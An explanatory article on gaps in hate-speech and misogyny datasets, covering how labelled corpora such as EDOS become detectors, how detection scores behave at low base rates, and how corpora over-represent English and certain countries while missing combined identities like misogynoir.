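# Gaps in hate-speech and misogyny datasets: languages, countries and combined identities

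## How a labelled corpus becomes a detector

Hate-speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people for their race, religion, gender, nationality or another part of their identity. Platforms use it to decide which posts to remove or send to a moderator, and researchers use it to measure abuse. The software relies on a detector, or classifier, which is a model that gives each post a label or a score. Developers build most detectors from a labelled corpus, a collection of posts that people have read and marked, for instance as "misogynistic" or "not misogynistic". Training adjusts the model to match their labels on those posts, and developers hope it will also label new posts as people would.

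Large language models reduce this dependence on labelled posts but do not end it. A developer can now skip the training and instruct a model in a prompt (zero-shot use), but someone still has to write the definition for the prompt and still needs labelled posts to check the model's answers.

### Hate speech, sexism and misogyny

A typical research definition of hate speech, written by the legal scholar John Nockleby in 2000, covers any communication that disparages a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, gender, sexual orientation or religion. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 definitions from laws, platform rules, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers, across more than 100 cultures, and broke each into its components. Gender is among the five most common components in every domain except law, where the top five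 are race, religion, hate, nationality and ethnicity.

In 17 of the 30 research papers that Korre and colleagues examined, the definition of hate speech came from another paper, a law or a platform's policy. Their case study is a corpus of tweets in Levantine Arabic, which is spoken in Syria and Jordan, among other places. The corpus's creators adopted Nockleby's wording. The Syrian legislation in the comparison concerns race alone, the Jordanian text stresses physical action and terrorism, and neither mentions gender or sexual orientation. One could well prefer Nockleby's broader definition, but either choice determines, before labelling begins, abuse of which groups counts as hate speech.

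In *Down Girl* (2017), the philosopher Kate Manne distinguishes sexism from misogyny, treating both as parts of a patriarchal order. Sexism is the set of beliefs that justifies this order, such as the belief that women are naturally less rational or naturally better at looking after children. Misogyny is the order's "law enforcement" branch, the hostility that women meet when they step out of line. On this account, a post arguing that women lack the temperament for politics is sexist, and repeated threats against a woman who stands for office are misogynistic, whether or not the sender hates women in general.

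Aidan McGlynn, in *Pornography and the Contrast Between Sexism and Misogyny*, accepts the distinction between the two but thinks Manne draws it too sharply. McGlynn argues that much mainstream pornography spreads a sexist ideology through scenes of violence and humiliation, so sexism is not necessarily milder than misogyny. This matters for anyone writing instructions for annotators (the people who assign the labels), who might otherwise use "sexism" for mild cases and "misogyny" for severe ones.

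Corpus builders often ignore the difference between sexism and misogyny, so the name of a corpus is a poor guide to its contents. *Divided by discipline* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024), a review of the computational literature, found that some papers treat the words as synonyms and others treat misogyny as a subset or an extreme form of sexism. *Resources for Automated Identification of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 63 datasets and found that 28 name sexism as their object, 16 name misogyny, and 19 include abuse over gender as one of several categories of hate speech. Most of the sexism datasets define the term thinly. One defines it as "hate against women", which other teams would call misogyny.

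### The chain, and where it loses people

One example is EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a corpus of 20,000 English comments, each marked sexist or not. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built it for a public competition and, in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, documented it more fully than most.

**Language and platform.** The comments come from Reddit and from Gab, a site with a largely right-wing user base, and date from August 2016 to October 2018. Kirk and colleagues deleted every entry that was not in English, and no later step restores the languages lost. A filter of this kind may also remove posts that mix English with another language (code-mixing). The choice of platform also affects which abuse a dataset captures, though less obviously. About half the datasets that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed draw on Twitter, which they attribute to easy access. They found no evidence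 that the needs of people who suffer the abuse had guided the choice. The datasets contain little of the abuse that reaches women through private messages.

Kirk and colleagues cite estimates that as little as 0.1% or 1% of posts are abusive. At those rates, 20,000 random comments would include between 20 and 200 abusive ones, only some of them sexist. To find more sexist comments, the team limited Reddit to 24 forums likely to contain them, then used six methods to draw 10,000 comments from each of two platforms. Some methods selected comments containing a word from a list of sexist terms, either alone or next to a word like "she". Others used scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity rater, and from a sexism classifier the team had trained on seven earlier corpora. One batch consisted of comments on which those two tools sharply disagreed. In the finished corpus, 24% of comments were sexist.

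The EDOS method is more careful than keyword sampling alone, which is the most common approach in the review by Abercrombie and colleagues. Only one of the 63 datasets they reviewed, a Korean one, relied on random selection. But EDOS still relies on existing word lists and corpora, so an insult specific to Black women that appears in neither is less likely to be selected. A group can therefore be missing from a dataset that covers its language. Such gaps are hard to identify in finished data. The Tigrinya portion of *AfriHate* (2025), a set of corpora in African languages, has 2,251 posts labelled as hate targeting politics and none labelled as targeting gender. Tigrinya speakers on Twitter may seldom attack women as women, or the collection may have missed those who do.

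Annotation guidelines can be prescriptive, meaning that annotators apply a fixed rule, or descriptive, meaning that they give their own judgement. EDOS is prescriptive, and its rule is broad, covering abuse of women based on their gender alone or on gender combined with another identity, such as being Black or Muslim. But its four categories and eleven finer types of sexism describe only the kind of attack (threats, insults, stereotypes, excuses for mistreatment), not which women it targets. A comment that degrades Muslim women as Muslim women therefore gets the same label as a similar attack on women in general, even though the definition explicitly includes combined identities.

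**Labelling and merging.** Three annotators read each comment, and an expert decided when they disagreed on whether it was sexist. All 19 annotators were women living in the UK. Of the 12 who answered a survey about themselves, one identified as Black British and one as mixed South Asian and White. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that any classifier built on the corpus will "inherit our values", which they describe as mostly Western and English-speaking. Merging three opinions into one label also discards the minority view, which may come from the only annotator who recognised a particular slur. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of how researchers design such datasets, criticises the practice for oversimplifying. EDOS did publish each annotator's label; Abercrombie and colleagues found only six datasets that did.

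The first labeller no longer has to be a person. In *From Triage to Impact* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled a Persian benchmark and the first author settled disagreements.

**Training and testing.** Kirk and colleagues split EDOS into 14,000 comments for training, 2,000 for tuning and 4,000 for the final test. Random splits like this are standard, but they draw the test posts from the same pool as the training posts, so anything the earlier steps left out is also missing from the test. A detector can therefore score well and still fail to detect abuse of Muslim women.

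**Deployment.** Whoever deploys the detector picks a cut-off, the score above which the system acts on a post, and runs the detector on unfiltered traffic. If the detector is a prompted language model, the wording of the definition matters again. Korre and colleagues tested three open models and found that their answers changed with the complexity of the definition in the prompt.

### Crenshaw's argument

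The loss of combined identities at the guideline step has a precedent in law. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, introduced the idea of intersectionality through court cases, including *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. In that case, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system perpetuated past discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a seniority-based layoff. The court would hear a claim about race or a claim about sex, "but not a combination of both". On sex, it pointed to the women the company had hired before 1964, who were white. It then dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit against the same employer.

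Crenshaw calls this way of thinking a single-axis framework. It treats the experience of white women as the standard for sexism and the experience of Black men as the standard for racism, and protects Black women only so far as their experience matches one or the other. Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars may hit a person from one direction or from several at once. Black women may face discrimination much as white women do, as Black men do, or in both ways at once. Sometimes they face it "as Black women", in a form that is not the sum of the other two.

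That last possibility is hard to capture in a corpus. A scheme with one box for race and one for gender improves on the court's approach because an annotator can tick both. But it works only if the racism and the sexism in a post are distinct enough for the annotator to notice each. Misogynoir, the combination of racism and misogyny directed at Black women, may rely on a stereotype that an annotator unfamiliar with it would not recognise as either racist or sexist. An intersectional label, which records that a post attacks someone for two or more identities together, is meant for that case.

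Another of Crenshaw's cases shows the difficulty of drawing conclusions from small groups. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* the court limited the plaintiff to figures for Black women, and there were too few of them in the relevant jobs for any disparity to count as proof. Test sets have the same problem. The EDOS test set has 16 comments in the category for threats of harm, so one more missed comment lowers the detector's hit rate for that category by about six percentage points.

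Discussions of "bias" in hate-speech data can conflate three complaints that need different evidence. The first is about which targets of abuse the corpus covers and labels. If attacks on Black women are missing, a detector will tend to miss them. The second is about whose posts the detector wrongly flags, which harms the people who wrote them. Two members of the EDOS team examined 100 comments that all ten of the best systems had misclassified, and found that counterspeech, such as a comment protesting at how men treat women, was a recurring kind of false alarm. The third is about who labels the data. Progress on one complaint may not help with the others. For example, hiring more Black annotators will not add misogynoir to a sample that contains none.

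### Reading the scores

Detectors are judged mainly by recall, the share of hateful posts they flag, and precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Lowering the cut-off score for flagging a post usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all cut-offs as the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that scores posts at random gets an average precision equal to the share of hateful posts in the test set, so 0.30 is weak on a test set that is 24% hateful but strong on one that is 1% hateful.

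The F1 score combines precision P and recall R at one cut-off, as 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the hateful and not hateful classes, so both count equally whatever their size. On EDOS, a program that always answers "not sexist" is right on 76% of the test comments. Its F1 is 0.86 for the "not sexist" class and 0 for the sexist class, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. The winning entry reached a macro-F1 of 0.87.

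Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators. It equals one minus the ratio of their observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two people each mark 10 posts in 100 as hateful, and 5 of those posts are the same. They agree on 90 posts, but alpha is only about 0.45, because two people who rarely choose "hateful" will agree on most posts by chance. *AfriHate* instead uses Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance spreads answers evenly over the categories and would give 0.80 for the same 100 posts. Agreement also depends on which posts are labelled, and *AfriHate* attributes high agreement in several of its languages to the selection of posts before labelling.

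All of these figures describe a particular test set, and precision carries over least well to other data. The table shows how a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate (it wrongly flags 5 in every 100 harmless posts) would perform on 100,000 posts as hateful ones become rarer.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Macro-F1 |
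|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.87 |
| 24% (as in EDOS) | 19,200 | 3,800 | 83% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 0.61 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 0.50 |

The detector is the same in every row. When 1% of posts are hateful, it catches 800 of the 1,000 hateful posts but also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so about six flags in seven are wrong. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% with no loss of recall. In practice a platform would probably raise the cut-off and accept more misses. Accuracy does not reflect this problem. It rises from 87.5% in the first row to 94.9% in the third, because nearly every post is harmless and the detector leaves most harmless posts alone. Comparisons between countries are affected too. If hateful posts make up 1% of traffic in one country and 0.1%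 in another, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate in both will have about one correct flag in seven in the first and one in sixty in the second.

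## Which languages and countries the corpora cover

Measuring a detector's precision in a country requires labelled posts from that country, but for most of the world's languages no review has found any. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on how moderation systems treat different languages and cultures, puts the number of languages above 7,000. The broadest count of hate-speech corpora found 49.

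### Counting by language

In *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) identified 492 corpora. They searched three academic databases in early 2022 for work on hate speech, cyberbullying, toxicity and general abuse. Of the 2,533 matching papers, 341 introduced new data, and some introduced several corpora. English accounts for 298 of the corpora (61%), followed by Arabic (37), Spanish (29), Russian (25), Bengali and French (22 each), German (20) and Hindi mixed with English (17). Nine in ten of the corpora contain a single language.

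The 61% is probably too high, because Yu and colleagues considered only papers written in English, and a team that builds a Russian or Turkish corpus may well describe it in Russian or Turkish. The number of such papers is unknown.

A second review, *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gives a much lower figure. It covered eight languages chosen in advance. Of 143 candidate corpora, the researchers kept 75 that were documented, obtainable and specifically about hate speech. English has 29 of the 75, or 39%. Arabic has 12, Spanish and German 7 each, Turkish and French 6 each, Portuguese 5 and Indonesian 3.

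The two percentages have different denominators, and the gap is wider when both are calculated over the same languages. Yu and colleagues give counts for five of the eight languages (English, Arabic, Spanish, French and German). English makes up 73% of their corpora in those five languages, against 48% for Tonneau and colleagues. More than half of this difference seems to come from the inclusion rules of Tonneau and colleagues, which excluded, among others, corpora about toxic or offensive language in general. The rules removed 46 of their 75 English candidates but only 22 of the 68 in other languages. Before that step, English made up 64% of their candidates in the five languages.

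Their requirement that corpora be accessible, by contrast, raises the English share a little. They could not obtain 3 of the 6 Indonesian corpora that would otherwise have qualified, or 3 of the 8 Portuguese ones, compared with 5 of the 34 English ones.

Counting posts instead of corpora changes the top of the ranking less than one might expect. English has 41% of the labelled posts in the eight languages and Arabic has 32%, but one corpus of 403,688 Jordanian tweets supplies 84% of the Arabic posts. Without it, Arabic falls to 7% and English rises to 56%.

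*Web(er) of Hate*, a 2025 survey of how researchers design these datasets, counted 135 corpora in 36 languages, including national varieties such as Mexican Spanish. English accounts for 55 of the corpora (41%), and Italian and German are next with 8 each. Nine more consist of posts that mix English with other languages.

### Corpora on sexism and misogyny

Only 13 of the 492 corpora in the largest review are about sexism, so narrower searches give better figures on gendered abuse. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a computer-science bibliography and a public catalogue of hate-speech datasets in April 2023. The 63 corpora they found cover 16 languages, and 26 of the corpora (41.3%) are only in English.

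That percentage understates English's share, because all nine multilingual corpora in the review also include English. English appears in 35 of the 63 corpora, or 56%. Spanish and Arabic appear in 8 each, and only 2 of the 8 Spanish corpora are in Spanish alone. The review's text mentions one Chinese corpus, made from posts on the platform Sina Weibo. Its table also lists a second, made from posts on a Taiwanese bulletin board, in which sex is one of several categories of hate. Either count is small for a language with so many speakers. The table lists no corpora in Russian, Turkish, Japanese or any language of sub-Saharan Africa.

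Luo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Literature Survey on Multimodal and Multilingual Sexism Detection*, searched for work published between 2016 and January 2025. Of the 50 corpora in their main list, 25 are in English alone and another 7 combine English with other languages. They accepted only papers written in English. So did Dutta and colleagues, who nevertheless concluded that the field neglects non-Western languages. Wang, Abdullah and Aris (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Automatic Sexism Detection in Social Media*, reviewed 48 studies and reported a lack of corpora in languages other than English and Spanish. Given the counts above, Arabic is probably another exception.

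| Review | Subject | Search ended | Corpora | Languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Hateful communication, broadly defined | March 2022 | 492 | 49 | 61% |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Hate speech only | Not stated (published 2024) | 75 | 8, fixed in advance | 39% |
| *Web(er) of Hate* | Hate, abuse and offensive language | February 2025 | 135 | 36 | 41% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Gender-based abuse | April 2023 | 63 | 16 | 41% English only, 56% with English |
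| Luo and colleagues | Sexism and misogyny | January 2025 | 50 | 16 | 50% English only, 64% with English |

Abercrombie and colleagues also report that 49 of their 63 corpora (77.8%) are in Indo-European languages. The Indo-European language family includes most languages of Europe, but also Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Persian, so this figure does not show how many corpora are in Western languages. Finnish, Hungarian and Basque are European but outside the family. The organisers of HASOC, a 2019 detection competition, used "Indo-European Languages" in its title for data in Hindi, German and English.

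Five of the 49 corpora are wholly or partly in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. The other 44 use only languages of European origin. They make up 70% of the full 63, compared with 77.8% when the five South Asian-language corpora are included.

Membership of the family also doesn't indicate how much data a language has. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, class Hindi among low-resource Indian languages, meaning languages with little data for training models. Some European languages also have little data. *BiaSWE* (2025) presents a misogyny resource for Swedish that it describes as probably the first, and *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) describes Polish as under-represented in hate-speech research, particularly in work on gendered abuse. *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in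 Hausa* (2025) introduced the first sexism corpus in Hausa, one of Africa's most widely spoken languages. Dividing languages into English, a middle group (Arabic, Spanish, German, French, Italian) and all others fits the counts better than dividing them into Western and non-Western.

All these figures count every corpus equally, regardless of size. In Abercrombie and colleagues' table, a set of 964 Arabic tweets counts as much as a set of 266,579 English ones. The figures are also out of date, because none of the searches ran beyond February 2025. They miss, for example, most of the fifteen African languages in *AfriHate*.

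### Is the English share falling?

Tonneau and colleagues report that, across the eight languages they studied, the English share of corpora fell steadily from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. *Web(er) of Hate* finds instead that the English share stayed about level from year to year, and suggests that differences in search scope and method probably explain the discrepancy.

Part of the disagreement may be arithmetic. The 39% that Tonneau and colleagues give for 2023 is the same as the English share of their whole collection. This suggests that each point in their series covers all the corpora published up to that year, whereas *Web(er) of Hate* compares the corpora published within each year. These two measures can behave very differently. Suppose researchers published four corpora in 2016, all in English, and ten in every later year, four of them in English:

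| Year | English share of that year's new corpora | English share of all corpora so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 100% | 100% |
| 2017 | 40% | 57% |
| 2019 | 40% | 47% |
| 2023 | 40% | 43% |

From 2017 onwards the mix of languages in new corpora does not change, yet the cumulative English share keeps falling because the all-English start makes up less and less of the total. *Web(er) of Hate* also leaves out years in which it found three corpora or fewer. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it may well remove the early years on which the decline depends. Yu and colleagues found only 23 corpora from before 2017, and almost all were in English.

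The other part is where each team looked. Tonneau and colleagues combined three sources, and the share of English candidates differs enormously between them:

| Where the candidates came from | Candidates | In English |
|---|---|---|
| The public catalogue of hate-speech datasets | 80 | 52 (65%) |
| An earlier review, published in 2021 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| A Google search for each language | 43 | 7 (16%) |

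Each row counts only corpora not found in the sources above it, so some of the contrast comes from the order of the rows. Even so, the searches by language found more Arabic, Spanish, Turkish, Portuguese and Indonesian corpora than the catalogue had.

*Web(er) of Hate* took most of its corpora from the same catalogue. For work published from 2023 onwards, it added the first three pages of results from Google Scholar searches with English keywords such as "hateful" and "offensive". Such a search will usually find a Bengali corpus only if its creators described it in English and enough people cite it to bring it near the top. The effect is visible in languages outside the eight. Yu and colleagues had found 25 Russian and 22 Bengali corpora by March 2022, using academic databases. *Web(er) of Hate* searched three years later and has 2 Russian corpora, 1 Bengali and 1 that mixes Bengali with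 English. Its broader subject matter cannot explain the difference, since Yu and colleagues also defined theirs broadly.

A search that starts from a catalogue weighted towards English, and continues in English, could record a stable English share while the true share fell. Conversely, a reviewer who searches hard for under-served languages only in recent years will see diversification whether or not it happened. Selection also shaped the sample in *HatePRISM* (2025), a study that compares laws, platform rules and research data. Its 38 dataset papers include, by design, most or all of the available datasets for low-resource languages. This is a reasonable choice for studying how researchers label hate, but it means the sample can't be used to measure the mix of languages in the field.

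Two lists of gender-abuse corpora give each corpus a year, and both suggest that the English-only share of new corpora has fallen. In the table of Abercrombie and colleagues, 10 of the 18 corpora published up to 2019 are in English only (56%), against 16 of the 45 from 2020 onwards (36%). In the list of Luo and colleagues, the figures are 12 of 16 (75%) and 13 of 34 (38%). Because these are shares of new corpora, the cumulative effect cannot explain the drop. The numbers are small and the two lists overlap, but both searches leaned towards English throughout, which should have been more likely to hide a decline than to create one.

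Yu and colleagues report a similar change in hate-speech data as a whole. Since 2018, researchers have published almost as many corpora a year in languages outside the top five as in English. Researchers from 59 countries had contributed by 2022, compared with nine countries before 2017. English's share of new corpora has probably fallen since the late 2010s, though by less than a fall from 100% to 39% implies. The number of English corpora has kept rising, however, so the gap in numbers between English and any other single language could still be widening.

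### From languages to countries

A corpus in English might contain posts from Nigeria, the United Kingdom or the United States. Tonneau and colleagues call the combination of a language and a country a geo-cultural context, and they tried to measure which contexts the existing corpora contain. They limited this analysis to Twitter, the most common source, and to English, Arabic and Spanish, which are each spoken in many countries.

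Published hate-speech corpora usually omit the location of each post's author to protect privacy, so Tonneau and colleagues had to reconstruct it. They first collected tweet IDs from the published files or by writing to the researchers, and succeeded for 9 of 15 English Twitter corpora, 6 of 11 Arabic ones and 4 of 6 Spanish ones. With the IDs, they could request each tweet's coordinates and the location its author had typed into their profile from Twitter's data service. If a tweet had coordinates, they assigned its author to the country containing them. Otherwise, they used Google's geocoding service to convert the profile text into a location.

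They rejected time zones, which do not separate neighbouring countries that share a language, and tools that recognise national varieties from the text, which are scarce outside English. The two clues they kept, tweet coordinates and profile locations, also have weaknesses. Only 1–2% of tweets have coordinates, which may show where someone was on holiday, and people write things like "Planet Earth" in their profiles.

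To check the method, they took 50 profile locations per language that Google had placed in a country and judged each by hand. Between 92% and 96% were right. They also examined 50 per language that Google had failed to place, and found that a person could have placed 12–16% of them, for instance by recognising a flag emoji or the phrase "Down Under". When the method gives a country, then, the country is nearly always the one the user claimed. The trouble is how often it gives none:

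| | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with ID numbers | 155,974 | 456,892 | 24,752 |
| Tweets whose author they could place in a country | 50,116 | 247,408 | 13,273 |
| Placed tweets as a share of all posts in that language's corpora | 8% | 52% | 27% |

They compared the authors whose countries they had identified with three other populations. The first was everyone who tweeted in the language during a single day, starting on 21 September 2022. The English data for that day contain about 116 million tweets. The second was the audience that Facebook's advertising tool reports for each country and language. It covers Facebook and Instagram users aged 13 and over, and they used it to represent social media users generally. The third was the number of speakers in each country, taken from published statistics.

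Most authors in the English corpora were in the United States and the United Kingdom. Jordan dominated the Arabic corpora, and Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish ones. All five countries have a much larger share of the corpora than of social media users or speakers. Australia and Canada are also over-represented, as are Saudi Arabia and Kuwait to a lesser extent. The under-represented countries include Nigeria, India and Pakistan in the English corpora, Iraq, Egypt and Algeria in the Arabic ones, and Peru, Colombia and Venezuela in the Spanish ones. Tonneau and colleagues see a general tendency for richer countries to be over-represented, though Jordan is an exception.

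Jordan's position reflects the corpus of 403,688 Jordanian tweets mentioned earlier, which is the largest in Arabic. Its creators deliberately collected posts from users in Jordan's main cities. Chile is prominent because one team chose to search for Chilean words. Calling this bias seems a little harsh, since the creators said what they were doing, and a developer who knows this can use the Jordanian corpus for Jordan and look elsewhere for Egypt. It becomes a problem when someone merges the Arabic corpora into one "Arabic" training set and uses a model trained on it in Cairo.

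English corpora are different because their creators almost never mention a country. Part of their skew toward the United States comes from Twitter, whose English-language users are disproportionately American. Country shares in the English corpora and the one-day Twitter sample have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation is 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic.

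Tonneau and colleagues also report large gaps between English corpora and Twitter, which are compatible with a high correlation between the two. A correlation shows whether countries with a high share in one population also have a high share in the other, and one very large country can dominate the calculation. If Americans were 40% of users in one group and 70% in the other, with every other country shrunk in proportion, the correlation would still be close to 1. The way researchers selected English posts thus appears to have raised the American share above Twitter's own, though no one announced that as an aim.

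The English results come from 8% of the posts, and Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data are probably not missing at random. Platforms and users delete some tweets, some corpora came without ID numbers, and people in some countries may be more willing to state where they live. Differences in willingness to give a location should matter least in the comparison with the one-day Twitter sample, since both sides depend on users giving one. They matter more in the comparisons with Facebook users and with speakers, where only the corpus data do.

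The speaker statistics also include second-language speakers for English but only native speakers for Spanish and Arabic. Many second-language speakers in India or Nigeria may never post in English, so the comparison with speaker numbers probably exaggerates how underrepresented those countries are. The Facebook comparison shows the same pattern and avoids this problem because it counts people who use the platforms in English.

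Tonneau and colleagues also left out posts that mix languages, although they note that such posts are common in India and Nigeria. A few mixed-language corpora exist for both countries, so developers there have slightly better material than the English figures imply. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* is more pessimistic, arguing that the resources for each language tend to miss mixed posts and that most safety evaluations contain none.

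The direction of the English result looks secure, because it would reverse only if the missing posts came overwhelmingly from under-represented countries, and nothing suggests that they do. The exact ratios for individual countries are much less certain.

### One word in two countries

The country matters because a word's meaning can vary between countries that share a language. In Spain, the verb *fregar* means to scrub or wash up, and telling a woman to do it can be a misogynistic taunt. In Ecuador, as in much of Latin America, it commonly means to pester or annoy someone. Tonneau and colleagues take this example from a study of hate-speech detection across varieties of Spanish.

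A detector trained on posts from Spain may treat the word as a sign of misogyny and wrongly flag an Ecuadorean who is complaining about a noisy neighbour. Detectors can also miss hate speech. The Fulani, an ethnic group, are a frequent target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or Britain, so a detector trained on American and British English will have seen few or no attacks on them.

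Annotators can make the same mistakes as detectors. Someone from Madrid may mark the Ecuadorean complaint as misogynistic, and someone from Quito may see nothing wrong with the taunt. So Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether the creators of each corpus reported where the posts and the annotators came from. They excluded synthetic corpora, whose posts researchers wrote or generated for the corpus. For 66% of the Spanish corpora and 63% of the Arabic ones, the creators report both origins and the two match at least in part, as when Spanish annotators label tweets from Spain and Mexico. For the English corpora, the creators never report both.

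The Spanish and Arabic percentages are based on few cases, about 4 of 6 Spanish corpora and 7 of 11 Arabic corpora. The English figure of zero is more reliable because it covers 25 corpora. Their creators typically name the platform the posts came from and the crowdsourcing service that supplied the annotators, neither of which identifies a country. In one well-known collection of English tweets, 48% of the crowdworkers were from Venezuela. They may have labeled the tweets well, but users of the labels can't easily find out how these workers read British or Nigerian slang, for example.

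Tonneau and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who build English corpora are less careful than those who build Arabic ones to match annotators and posts by country. First, speakers of some varieties of Arabic, such as Moroccan and Syrian, may not understand each other, so a team has to match annotators to posts to get usable labels. An American and a Kenyan can read each other's tweets well enough for a mismatch to go unnoticed. Second, most English tweets, and most of the researchers who study English hate speech, come from the United States, which makes it easy to treat English as American by default.

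Tonneau and colleagues recommend that dataset creators tie a corpus to a country as well as a language, either by searching for local words or by collecting posts only from users in a given place, and that they recruit annotators from the same place. *Web(er) of Hate* found only five corpora among its 135 whose creators filtered posts by geography.

### Why the skew arose

Yu and colleagues attribute the dominance of English mainly to cost and incentives. Reliable labels are expensive in any language, and a new language may require word lists and processing tools that already exist for English. Creators of an English corpus can also expect more users, and so more visibility. Yu and colleagues offer this explanation as plausible and did not survey researchers about their motives.

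The number of US-based researchers only partly explains why so many corpora are in English. US-based authors contributed to 135 of the 492 corpora, or 27%, the largest share of any country. India and the United Kingdom follow with 57 each, and Germany and Italy with 32 each. But 298 corpora are in English, so at least 163 of them had no US-based author, and at least 106 had no author based in either the United States or the United Kingdom. Yu and colleagues point out that English is the most common choice even for researchers in countries where it has no official status.

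Corpora in other languages depend much more on researchers in the countries where those languages are spoken. Bengali corpora come mainly from Bangladesh, Russian ones from Russia and Indonesian ones from Indonesia. This makes sense for data that require local knowledge. It also means that a language gets corpora only when researchers in the right country have the money to make them and choose to do so, even though an English corpus would be cheaper and would probably attract more attention. Countries with few such researchers, or where researchers' careers depend on international citations, are at a disadvantage.

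Access to platforms explains another part of the uneven coverage. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, Twitter attracted researchers because it had an official download channel and comparatively lenient rules on sharing posts. In the collection of Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter is the source of 92% of the Arabic corpora, 86% of the Spanish and 83% of the Turkish, compared with about half of the English. A country where people argue mostly on Facebook or in private messaging groups will hardly appear in Twitter data, however many people there speak the language. Tonneau and colleagues expect the same problem with Reddit, whose users are also unevenly spread, but they did not test this.

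Dependence on Twitter also makes the country skew harder to study now. Most Twitter corpora contain only ID numbers, for legal and privacy reasons, so anyone who wants the text or the author's location has to request it from the platform. Abercrombie and colleagues warn that deleted posts and changes to Twitter's access rules are likely to make this difficult. Repeating the country analysis with newer corpora would face the same problems.

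Later research inherits whatever mix of countries the older corpora contain. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of detectors in 14 languages, takes its English posts from a pool of 360,494 that it credits to Tonneau and colleagues. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) sets a new Lithuanian corpus beside an English collection of 360,493 comments, apparently the same pool. *When Does Hate Transfer?* draws about 10,000 posts per language, half of them hateful, so that English does not look better merely because there is more of it. This improves on using everything available, but it does not change which countries the English posts come from. If the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues could assign to a country are any guide, an "English" score from such a test mostly describes how well a detector handles American and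 British posts.

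## How corpora outside English are made

A team that wants to detect misogyny in Hausa or Swedish can translate an English corpus or collect and label local posts. Translation takes less work because someone has already found and sorted the posts. The first Hausa sexism corpus relies heavily on translation. Bilingual translators put comments from EDOS, an English corpus of Reddit and Gab comments, into Hausa, and the team then relabelled them to fit local norms.

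Even a perfect translation of EDOS contains only what people wrote in English. *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* therefore adds a survey of 66 Hausa speakers, who defined sexism in their own words and gave everyday examples, such as that a woman is best suited to the home or that nobody takes women's advice. Neither statement contains an insult, so a translated list of English slurs would not find them. The Hausa labellers also marked another phrase as sexist, which calls women the ornament of the town, although it sounds like praise.

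Small changes in wording matter too. A few extra words turn the statement about women and the home into a question, which the labellers marked as not sexist. GPT-5, prompted with five labelled examples, still flagged it as sexist.

The detector scores in the Hausa paper are hard to interpret. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.86 with five examples in its prompt but 0.73 with ten. XLM-R, a multilingual model that the team trained further (fine-tuned) on labelled posts, reached 0.84. Extra examples should not normally lower the score this much, which suggests a small test set, but the paper does not give the size of the test set or the corpus. The team also took non-sexist texts from an earlier Hausa corpus on offensive language, so a model may partly be learning to tell translated English from original Hausa. In the survey, 87% of respondents were men.

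For *BIDWESH*, Fayaz, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) translated 9,183 comments from a large corpus of standard Bangla into three regional dialects of Bangladesh, with gender as one of four types of hate. Researchers can use the parallel versions to test fairly whether a detector handles the same abuse worse in dialect. But an insult used only in Chittagong will be missing unless a translator happened to supply it, even though the risk of missing regional slurs was a main reason for building the corpus.

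Most other teams start from local posts. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) documents the process most fully. Its corpus has 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 each from India, Kenya and Nigeria.

### Finding the posts

Because abuse is rare, teams usually search for posts that contain words from a list. This keyword sampling excludes any post without a listed word, however hateful, from both the training and test data. Suppose 40% of a country's misogynistic posts contain a listed word, and a detector trained on such posts catches 90% of them but only 30% of the rest. Its recall will be 90% on the test set but 54% on all the country's misogynistic posts.

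Keyword lists often start as translations too. For *BiaSWE*, a dataset of 450 posts from the Swedish forum Flashback, a Danish speaker helped translate the keywords of a Danish corpus, and seven experts from universities and civil society removed some and proposed others. The final 118 entries range from the Swedish word for "woman" to English slang such as "Chad". Neutral words like "woman" widen the search considerably, but *BiaSWE* acknowledges that its keywords favour explicit misogyny. The dataset cannot show how much subtle or newly coined abuse they miss.

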